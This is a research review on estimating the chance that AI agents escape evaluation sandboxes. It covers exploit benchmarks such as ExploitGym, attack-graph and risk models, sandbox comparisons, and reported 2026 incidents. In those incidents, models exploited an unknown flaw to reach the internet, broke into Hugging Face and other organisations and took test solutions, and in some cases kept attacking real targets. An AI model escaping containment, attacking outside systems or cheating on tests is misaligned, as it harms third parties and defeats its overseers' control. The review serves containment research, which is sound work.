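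*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests the next step, exploiting a known flaw. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn these into an exploit that runs code with privileges it should not have. The benchmark has 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities, many of them from CyberGym. The tasks cover ordinary programs (520), the Linux kernel (193) and V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript (185). OpenAI's models were attempting this benchmark when they escaped in July 2026.

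To prove success, the agent must retrieve a secret value that it can't reach by legitimate means. A separate AI judge reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the agent used the intended flaw. Of two such judges, one agreed with human experts on all 58 attempts in a sample, and the other agreed on 56.

In the main experiment, each agent had one attempt at each task, lasting up to two hours, with common defences turned off. The AI developers also removed the safeguards that normally block such requests. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, and GPT-5.4 solved 54. No other model solved more than 15.

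Wang and colleagues then repeated the solved tasks with standard defences on, including random arrangement of a program's memory:

| Tasks | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret retrieved through any flaw, defences off | 226 | 210 | 65 |
| Secret retrieved through the intended flaw, defences off | 157 | 120 | 54 |
| Solved again with defences on | 45 | 21 | 3 |

The defences stopped most of the exploits, but not all. The kernel tasks are the most similar to escaping containment, because the agent starts in a sandbox inside a virtual machine and must defeat the kernel to get out. GPT-5.5 solved 22 of the 193 kernel tasks with defences off and 8 with them on. Claude Mythos Preview solved 12 with defences off and 3 with them on. Wang and colleagues consider these successes an especially strong sign of advanced ability, because kernel flaws often depend on timing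 and a failed attempt gives the attacker little information.

The first row of the table is also evidence about agents' ability to find flaws themselves. In 69 tasks for Claude Mythos Preview and 90 for GPT-5.5, the agent succeeded by using a flaw other than the one it had been given. It usually came across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the intended one. Less often, it decided that the intended flaw was useless and searched the rest of the program for another.

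This fits the view that flaws are plentiful, at least in the older software that the benchmark uses. But people had already found and fixed many flaws in those versions, so the agents may have known about some of these flaws from their training. The results therefore show that agents can find and use flaws that their instructions don't mention, but they don't measure how often agents find flaws that nobody knows about.

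Government testing also shows rapid progress. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) reports that AISI tested more than 30 leading systems and found that success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from roughly 10% to 50% over two years. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* reports that models could find and exploit weaknesses that researchers had deliberately added to containers. The ExploitGym scores date from May 2026 and are best read as a minimum for later systems.

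### Why a benchmark score is not the probability of a step

Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 of 898 tasks, or about 17%. Siddik warns that such scores don't estimate the risk of real attacks, and for several reasons it would be wrong to enter 0.17 in an attack graph for every step that needs an unknown flaw.

In ExploitGym, the agent starts out knowing that a flaw exists, roughly where it is and how to trigger it. Discovering these things is much of the work of using an unknown flaw. In an early experiment that Siddik describes, GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of recently disclosed critical flaws when it had their descriptions, but 7% without them. Current models are far more capable, so the size of that gap is out of date, but finding a flaw is still a separate task from exploiting it. A probability for the whole step would also have to include the chance that a suitable flaw exists.

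The score can also be too low. Wang and colleagues did not have a working exploit for every task, so some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit. In that case, the success rate on exploitable flaws would be higher than 17%. The benchmark also counts only exploits that run code, while an agent might cross a boundary in other ways, such as by reading a protected file.

The time limit also affects the result. Wang and colleagues gave two models up to six hours per task. Claude Opus 4.6 made almost all of its progress in the first 30 minutes and levelled off at about 15 tasks. Claude Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks after two hours and had not clearly levelled off by the end. If an agent will have more than two hours, a probability measured with a two-hour limit could therefore be much too low for a stronger model, even if it is fairly accurate for a weaker one.

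Repeated attempts are harder to account for, because a 17% score can arise in different ways. The agent might have a 17% chance of solving each task, in which case ten independent attempts would solve a given task with probability 1 − 0.83¹⁰, or about 84%. Or it might always solve 17% of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case ten attempts would be no better than one. The truth is probably between the two, but one attempt per task isn't enough to tell where. Across all the experiments, including the longer ones, the models together solved 239 tasks, so at least some tasks that weren't solved in one run were solved in another.

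Successes are also correlated. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had 91 solved tasks in common, but would have had only about 157 × 120 / 898 = 21 if they had succeeded independently. Some flaws are easier to exploit than others, and both models tended to exploit the easier ones. So if one agent fails to exploit a flaw in an evaluation environment, a second agent is less likely to succeed than its average score suggests.

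An agent skilled enough to find and use one unknown flaw is more likely to succeed with a second, so multiplying two benchmark scores as if the steps were independent could make a path through two unknown flaws look much harder than it is.

A score reflects the agent's choices and the safeguards around it, as well as its ability. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 tasks, fewer than the older Claude Opus 4.6, partly because it often decided early that a flaw was unusable and stopped. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks for safety reasons. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's normal safeguards back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards an exploit in any task. The safeguards blocked it before its first action in 88.2% of tasks.

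### Four ways to represent the uncertainty

Researchers have used counts, base rates, probability distributions and expert judgement to represent what they don't know about unknown flaws.

Calculating a count such as k requires no data on how often people find flaws, but the count does not change when the agent is more capable.

A base rate estimates how likely an event is from how often similar events happened in the past. Its accuracy depends on the comparison group, and no published group closely resembles one agent searching one environment. The 90 exploited zero-day vulnerabilities that Google counted come from an unknown number of attackers and attempts. EPSS has a similar limitation and covers only known flaws. RAND's 5.7% is the share of vulnerabilities in a private stockpile that others disclosed within a year, so it measures how often independent searches find the same flaw, not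 how often a search succeeds.

A distribution shows a range of possible values and how likely each one is. McQueen and colleagues' log-normal curve shows that some flaws stay secret for weeks and others for years, which an average of 132 days would hide. But the curve depends on data, which can change. The average lifespan at one of the two companies rose from 113 to 170 days between the first and second periods of the study. The uncertainty can also remain large after careful modelling. In another report, RAND estimated that keeping at least five cyber weapons working for five years would cost between $125 million and $375 million. The range was wide because the lifespans of flaws and the complexity of the weapons were so uncertain.

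Structured expert judgement uses specialists' opinions in place of missing data and collects them under rules that limit common errors. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) argues that early estimates of AI risk have to rely heavily on this method because there are few precedents, and notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used it to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. Experts can consider a specific agent and a specific boundary, which none of the public statistics describe. However, experts on AI agents may have little more than benchmark scores to draw on, whereas nuclear engineers have decades of operating records.

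An analyst could combine these approaches, for example by using k to identify the shortest path, asking experts about each step on it, and representing their answers as distributions.

### Models of AI-enabled cyber risk

The most detailed example of this kind of combination concerns criminals and governments that use AI to attack others. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of such attacks, ranging from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading government. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, led the project. Each model estimates the yearly economic damage from four factors: the number of attackers, how often each one attacks, the probability that an attack succeeds, and the harm a successful attack causes.

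The researchers divided each attack into broad stages from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as gaining initial access and moving between machines. They had considered building the models from attack trees, which resemble attack graphs, but a tree for one typical network would not represent the variety of real networks, and data about specific networks is scarce. Experts would also have had to estimate too many probabilities. Testers of an AI agent have less reason to avoid detail because they know exactly which environment they want to assess, but they would still have little data and many probabilities to estimate.

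An attack succeeds only if every stage does. For stages s₁ to sₙ and a benchmark score B, the probability is

P(success) = P(s₁ | B) × P(s₂ | s₁, B) × … × P(sₙ | sₙ₋₁, B).

Experts estimate the probability of each stage assuming the previous one succeeded, so they can raise the estimate for a later stage if earlier success suggests a skilled attacker. The benchmark score also helps, since a more capable AI system should do better at several stages at once. The formula can therefore account for some of the shared skill that simply multiplying scores would miss, though the experts have to judge how strong the effect is.

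Some stages offer several techniques. If the attacker can try them all, the model uses the OR rule, as attack graphs do. If the attacker has time for only one, the model uses a separate rule that Murray and colleagues call CHOICE. The distinction is useful for modelling an agent with a limited budget.

To set the probabilities for a model of ransomware attacks on small companies, the researchers recruited nine cybersecurity experts. For each factor, the experts considered AI systems that could solve benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. They gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value fell within that range. After discussing their reasons in a workshop, they answered again. Ten factors and five levels of difficulty would have required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, so the researchers skipped factors that already had a probability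 of at least 85% without AI.

The researchers fitted a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1, to each expert's answers about a probability. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from these distributions and calculates the result each time. Each draw used only one expert's answers, because an expert who thinks AI is very capable will probably give high values for several stages, and mixing experts' answers would have hidden this connection.

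For the other eight models, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the part of five experts. On the ransomware model, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The total increase in risk differed by more than a factor of ten in some cases. Nobody knows the true values, so these comparisons measure only how much Claude and the human experts disagreed.

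The human experts also disagreed with one another, most of all about quantities. Some whose best guess was far from the group's average gave wide ranges, as a cautious expert might, but others did not. One expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI ability. Another gave a value three times lower than the figure for attackers without AI, perhaps because they had overlooked that figure.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems available in late 2025 increased the estimated risk. Murray and colleagues present these results as illustrations and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. The figures also can't be reused for containment, because they involve different attackers, targets and goals. For example, one might estimate the probability that criminals with AI will break into a small company, rather than that an agent will get out of a test.

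### The case for and against a probability

Considerable evidence supports critics of numerical estimates. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) identifies scarce data and rapid change as the main problems in modelling cyber risk. Attackers adapt to new defences, so a risk model built on past attacks soon becomes outdated. AI makes this worse because a new AI system can have abilities that the previous one lacked.

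Murray and colleagues partly answer the objection about change by linking each estimate to a benchmark score. When a new AI system appears, an analyst can enter its score instead of asking the experts again. This works only while the benchmark has tasks that the best systems can't solve. Once they can solve every task, a more capable system gets the same score and therefore the same estimate.

Murray and colleagues' main argument for using numbers is that experts can then see exactly where they disagree. Two people may both call an escape "unlikely" when one means one run in a hundred and the other means one in a million. If they estimate each step, they may discover that they differ only about whether the agent can find a flaw in the kernel. Murray and colleagues also argue that nobody can work out how much a safeguard reduces risk without an estimate of that risk. Insurers similarly want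 numbers because they have to express cyber risk in money.

Leaving unknown flaws out of a probabilistic attack graph sets the probability that an agent finds and uses one to 0, while assuming that it always succeeds makes almost every environment look insecure. A range based on stated evidence is easier to defend than either extreme, and testers can check whether their preferred design is still the best across the whole range.

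A range is much less useful for estimating the fraction of runs that end in an escape. If the estimate for each of three steps could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the estimate for the whole path could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The zero-day statistics and benchmark scores don't narrow that range much, because neither measures how often one agent finds and exploits an unknown flaw in a given environment.

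## Applying the methods to AI evaluation environments

Researchers developed most of these methods for company networks, but AI evaluation environments have different components. AISI's toolkit gives testers three ways to build an environment. Docker Compose runs a group of containers together, Kubernetes starts and stops containers as demand changes, and Proxmox runs full virtual machines, which provide stronger isolation for high-risk tests.

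Attack graphs already exist for Docker and Kubernetes systems, and for systems that train and run machine-learning models. They mostly describe how an outsider could get in, but testers need to know whether an agent that starts inside can get out.

### Containers and clusters

Containers on the same machine share its operating system kernel, while virtual machines each have their own. An attack graph of containers therefore has to include movement across the network from one container to another and movement out of a container through the host machine.

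*Attack graph generation for microservice architecture* (Ibrahim, Bozhinoski and Pretschner, 2019) presents a tool that generates attack graphs for applications made of microservices, small programs that usually run in separate containers. The tool builds the graph from the application's Docker Compose file, which lists the containers and the connections between them. Testers who use Docker Compose with Inspect already have such a file.

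For *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications* (2024), researchers tried to run this tool and 12 others that can work out the structure of microservice applications. This tool recovered the structure, but they could not run it fully because it needed an operating system whose support ended in 2021. They also saw no sign that it detected extra privileges granted to containers, as it should have. Such privileges can weaken the barrier between a container and its host, so missing them would matter for containment.

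*Resource-aware Cyber Deception for Microservice-based Applications* (2023) uses an attack graph to decide where to place decoys. Each node is a microservice, and an arrow runs from one to another if an attacker can move that way, either through the second service's interface or by escaping a container. When two services run on the same machine, the calculation also counts flaws in the layer that separates them. Moving one service to another machine can therefore make it harder to reach.

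Each arrow's weight represents how vulnerable its destination is. The weight can be any positive number, so an analyst can't multiply the weights along a path as if they were probabilities. An escape in this graph also leads only to another part of the same application, while testers worry about an escape from the whole environment.

Other work focuses on finding and fixing weak configurations. *Towards a Security Stress-Test for Cloud Configurations* (2022) describes algorithms that look for vulnerabilities and suggest repairs. The researchers tried them on Docker containers and left tests with hundreds or thousands of containers to future work. *Standing on the Shoulders of Giant(Dog)s* (Terriac, Fox and Schweisguth, 2024) presents KubeHound, an attack graph model for Kubernetes.

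*CORAL* (Tayouri, Sgan Cohen et al., 2025) uses logical attack graphs, the type that MulVAL produces, to assess the risk to container-based systems. The paper notes that the code and the settings of running containers change often, and that much of the code comes from third parties. A graph of an evaluation environment could go out of date for the same reasons, especially if the agent is allowed to install software.

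Companies can also buy this kind of analysis. Microsoft's *Attack path analysis and enhanced risk-hunting for containers* describes a service that searches a graph of a customer's cloud systems for paths to important machines and data. The service flags containers that have special privileges or are exposed to the internet, and lets the customer sort the paths by risk level. A risk level can help an administrator decide which path to close first, but it isn't an estimate of how often an attack would succeed.

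### Machine-learning production systems

*Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (Bitton, Maman and colleagues, 2021) extends MulVAL to systems that automatically collect data, train a model and use it to make predictions. The original MulVAL treats training data as an ordinary file. It can derive that an attacker could change the file, but not that the change would affect the model's decisions.

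The extension adds facts about models, their training data and the programs that process the data, as well as rules for attacks on the models themselves. Under one rule, for example, an attacker can trick a model into giving wrong answers if the model is vulnerable to such tricks, the attacker can send it queries, and the attacker knows what task it performs.

Bitton and colleagues then assign probabilities to the steps. For ordinary software flaws they use the access complexity rating from version 2 of CVSS, as Singhal and Ou did, but with different values: 0.35 for high complexity, 0.61 for medium and 0.71 for low. They leave out the other exploitability ratings because the graph already represents those conditions.

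CVSS wasn't useful for scoring attacks on models, so the researchers created a scoring system for them. Eight experts compared pairs of attack features, judging, for example, which of two kinds of access is harder to get. Their agreement was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, which the researchers consider strong. The experts judged severity, not how often the attacks succeed.

The demonstration uses an invented network with eight components, including a public web server, a prediction service, a store of training data and two firewalls. The researchers look for ways to trick the model and find two. They multiply the likelihood of each path by its impact to get a risk score:

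| Path | Likelihood | Impact | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query the prediction service directly | 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.2 |
| Take over the web server, change the training data, then exploit the altered model | 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 = 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.1 |

The second path would do more damage, but the first requires fewer steps, so the researchers recommend closing it first. The scores of 0.2 and 0.1 include impact, so they are not probabilities.

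The paper's formula and demonstration are inconsistent, which affects this result. The formula assigns 0.35 to attacks on models that perform well and 0.71 to attacks on models that perform badly, but the demonstration uses 0.35 for an attack with low performance. The demonstration is probably right, because an attack that performs well should be more likely to succeed. With the formula's values, the second path would also score about 0.2, and there would be no clear reason to close the first path first.

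Bitton and colleagues did not test the predictions by attacking a real system. In their work the model is a target, while in an evaluation environment it is the potential attacker, and this changes which connections matter. In the demonstration, a firewall lets internal machines contact the internet on one port. Neither attack path uses that connection, but an agent that started on an internal machine could use it to get out without exploiting any flaw.

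### The missing escape probability

None of this work calculates how likely an AI agent is to escape from an evaluation environment, and no one else appears to have published such a calculation. Siddik reviewed 99 sources on AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks and found no existing survey that treated the agent, its evaluation environment and the response to an incident as a single security problem. Siddik's search was not exhaustive, so someone may have done the calculation.

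Testers who wanted to use attack graphs to estimate an AI agent's chance of escape would have to put together much of the method themselves. Tayouri and colleagues reported in 2022 that no tool was available for generating Bayesian attack graphs, so an analyst would have had to add probabilities to the output of a tool such as MulVAL.

The closest published measurements are success rates from tests in which researchers deliberately weaken a sandbox and see whether a model gets out. These rates apply only when the weakness is present, so a tester would also need to know how likely a real environment is to have that weakness.

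### Grades and comparisons of isolation

AISI's guidance helps testers decide how much isolation an evaluation needs, but it doesn't estimate the chance of an escape. The people responsible for an evaluation and their technical leads can use the guidance's three axes of isolation (tools, host and network) to discuss risks and choose protections case by case. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the evaluation organisations METR and Apollo Research have also adopted AISI's sandboxing tools.

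Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, use AISI's grades to define the situation they study. An operator runs untrusted code, such as programs written by an AI agent, on machines that the operator trusts. They compare five products that isolate this code in three ways:

- Arrakis, e2b and microsandbox use microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernels.
- gVisor places a substitute kernel between the code and the real one.
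- Daytona uses ordinary containers, which share the host's kernel.

Their first measurement is the attack surface, meaning the parts of the host that code in the sandbox could affect. They counted how many different system calls, or requests to the host's kernel, each product made while running the same programs. They also checked 14 kernel features that have been involved in past escapes or privilege flaws, and counted how many the code could reach:

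| Product | Type of isolation | Different system calls under heavy load | Risky features within reach, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrakis | MicroVM | 8 | 12 |
| e2b | MicroVM | 13 | 7 |
| Microsandbox | MicroVM | 25 | 11 |
| gVisor | Substitute kernel | 41 | 5 |
| Daytona | Container | 62 | 11 |

Arrakis looks safest by the first count and least safe by the second. Whether a reachable feature can be exploited also depends on the kernel version and the other defences. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore decline to combine their measurements into an overall ranking, and argue that different operators will care about different properties.

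They also examined how quickly each product receives security patches. The developers of the underlying isolation software usually had a patch ready when a flaw became public, but the products did not always use it. Daytona's standard installation included the latest patches. The version that e2b installed by default on customers' own machines had not changed for 399 days, and arrakis had last updated its version in February 2025, more than a year before the study. An attack graph based only on the software inside a sandbox would miss any known flaws that these delays left in the sandbox itself.

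The last measurement is fuzzing, in which a program sends large numbers of unusual inputs to software to find flaws. gVisor had the best record. The software behind microsandbox had no public fuzzing by its developers, no academic study and no published vulnerabilities. Andronchik and Lokhmakov do not count the lack of published vulnerabilities in its favour, because nobody may have looked for them. They also record an inconclusive test separately from a pass. Standard attack graphs do not make this distinction, and they treat a flaw that nobody has looked for as absent.

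The comparison leaves out attacks on the systems that manage the sandboxes, attacks that exploit the hardware, and exploits of unpublished flaws. It could help a tester choose among the five products and identify what to include in an attack graph, but it does not estimate how likely an agent is to break out of any of them.

### The weakest-link rule

Singh and colleagues focus on how much a sandbox experiment can prove. Their description of an experiment covers the boundary, the system under test, the monitoring, the means of intervention and the residual risk. It also includes a model of the environment, the inputs the experimenter can vary and the records the experiment produces.

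They then define fifteen dimensions on which to judge the evidence for a claim. Only some of these are necessary for a given claim, and under the weakest-link rule, the claim can be no stronger than the evidence on the weakest necessary dimension. In one of their examples, a warehouse robot's sensors record the force of every contact. If the gripper's calibration file is missing, even a complete record may not support a claim that the robot's contacts are safe.

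Strong evidence about one input to an attack graph can't make up for weak evidence about another. Suppose a tester claims that an agent will escape in fewer than one run in a thousand. The claim depends on which machines can communicate, which flaws they have and how often the agent can exploit them. If the exploit probabilities come from CVSS scores, the claim is only as well supported as those scores, even if the tester has checked every connection and combines the probabilities with an exact method.

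The rule does not produce a probability, and reviewers still have to decide which kinds of evidence are necessary and how strong each one is. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about the same environment, but they would have to name the evidence they considered weakest, which reviewers can leave out when they give only a single probability.

Singh and colleagues also consider the reverse threat, that something interferes with the experiment or its records. An escaped agent could do both kinds of harm by damaging outside systems and obtaining test answers that make its score meaningless.

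### Containment failures disclosed in 2026

Both kinds of harm occurred in the incident that OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July in *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. The evaluation environment had no direct internet access and could install software only through an internal service, which ran another company's program. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that program and eventually reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took the solutions to the test they were attempting.

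Anthropic responded by reviewing 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. On 30 July it reported three incidents, across six runs, in which models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. This happened because internet access had been left open by mistake in environments built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other, and neither knew the connection was open.

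In a further assessment in September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven runs. The first review had missed it because the automated search overlooked a set of records with internet access. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including many from outside cybersecurity testing, and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

Other organisations disclosed failures with the same cause. In *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had broken into a real website from one of Irregular's environments, which was supposed to be offline. OpenAI said this involved neither an unknown flaw nor a sophisticated escape. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on US Representative Ted Lieu's website, reports that Meta also disclosed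 a break-in by a model it was developing. That model reached the internet because an outside tester made a configuration mistake.

AISI's *Incident Report* from August describes a different kind of failure. AISI had given agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. AISI does not count this as an escape because the agents used a connection it had provided and did not break out of their sandbox.

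An attack graph could have represented that connection correctly without predicting what happened. A network rule can allow an agent to contact a public website, but the agent can use the same connection to download a tool or to deceive the site's users. AISI says it had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Its network settings could have stayed the same while the risk increased.

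### A missing flaw and a false connection

The two causes of escape correspond to different errors in an attack graph. In OpenAI's July incident, a graph could have shown every connection correctly and still omitted the escape path, because nobody knew about the flaw in the internal service. In the incidents at Irregular, a graph based on the intended design would have shown some connectivity incorrectly.

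| | Unknown flaw in an internal service | Internet access left open by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the graph | A missing vulnerability | A missing connection |
| Unknown flaws needed to get out | At least one | None |
| Would a scan for known flaws reveal it? | No | No, because no software is faulty |
| A check that could reveal the risk | Assume a flaw in each service and look for new paths | Try to reach the internet from inside before the test |

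MulVAL's method of adding hypothetical bugs could have shown that part of the boundary depended on a single program, the internal service, as long as the analyst had included the service and its connections. It would not have shown how likely the models were to find a flaw in that program.

Siddik found no benchmark dedicated to attacks on running services of this kind. It is unclear whether testers can list all the ways to attack such a service and protect it without preventing agents from installing the software they need. Blocking the service would make the environment safer but would break some evaluations.

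A false connection is easier to detect, because testers can check it directly. Anthropic acknowledges that testing every possible route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the runs live would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Testers who rent an environment from another company may not have the files used to build it, or may misunderstand what the company promised, so they have more reason to test the connections themselves.

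Correcting the connection would also change which probability the tester needs to estimate. Getting onto the internet required no exploit, so the main uncertainty was whether a model would use that access to attack a real system. Anthropic tested this in its September assessment with a simulated exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

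These are some of the most relevant published numbers for an attack graph of an evaluation environment, because they describe specific agents in a specific situation. But they apply only when the environment has the mistake and the task can't be solved legitimately. Anthropic is also cautious about applying them to the real world. Whenever the two newer models acted harmfully, they had first stated that the environment was simulated, which was true in the exercise.

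The assessment also shows that a single run can be a poor guide to how a model usually behaves. In one of the original incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack once it recognised that the target was real. When Anthropic restarted the run from earlier points, the model continued attacking in most of the reruns. An analyst who had seen only the original run could have wrongly concluded that the model would reliably stop.

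### Why the incidents do not yield a probability

It may be tempting to divide the number of runs with an incident by the number that Anthropic reviewed and call the result an escape probability. Siddik, who examined the July disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, concludes that they provide neither an incident frequency nor an escape probability, for several reasons:

- The two companies' incidents involved different environments, causes and consequences, so they are not repeated observations of the same event.
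- The information comes from organisations that were involved and whose investigations were still under way. OpenAI and Hugging Face each described the same intrusion, so their accounts do not confirm each other independently.
- The records do not establish how often such failures recur, or whether the same causes exist in other evaluations.
- They do not show whether a particular instruction, filter or rule would have prevented the outcome, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of a safeguard.

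OpenAI's July statement also gives no total number of comparable runs, so a rate can't be calculated from it. Anthropic did publish a total, but it combines runs with different models and tasks. Anthropic selected those runs because they could have had internet access, so some may not have had it.

The incidents were not independent either. Four of the original six runs were attempts at the same evaluation and affected the same organisation, and all of the environments came from one company. The proportion therefore combines the chance that the environment was set up wrongly with the chance that a model then used the mistake to attack a real system, so a tester who already knows whether the environment can reach the internet cannot use it.

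The fourth incident, which Anthropic disclosed after Siddik's review, also shows that escapes can go unnoticed. Anthropic's first search missed a set of relevant records, and two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them. Researchers can compare a predicted escape rate with the actual rate only if they detect the escapes that happen.

### The call for an escape bound

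Siddik proposes that each evaluation come with an argument that its environment will contain the agent. The argument would describe the configuration, the tools and privileges available to the agent, every permitted route out of the environment, and the threats it covers. It would also include "a measured or justified bound on escape for that setting".

A bound is an upper limit on the chance of escape. It can be easier to defend than an exact estimate because a tester only has to show that the true chance is no higher. Siddik does not explain how to calculate a bound or suggest what limit would be acceptable. The review suggests sandbox escape tests and formal verification as possible components. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to check that a system obeys stated rules.

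Both work best when the tester knows in advance what the agent can use. Siddik warns that protections give less assurance if an agent can find or install new tools during a run. A bound calculated for the original set of tools might then no longer apply. OpenAI's evaluation allowed agents to install software, so this problem can arise even in an otherwise tightly restricted environment.

Siddik also recommends steps that don't require a bound. Before a run, testers should list and test all routes to the internet, record which systems the agent may attack, and limit its credentials and tools to those systems. During the run, they should keep enough network records to notice a violation quickly, and someone should have the authority to stop the evaluation. Siddik bases these measures on the incidents but does not claim that any one of them would have prevented the escapes.
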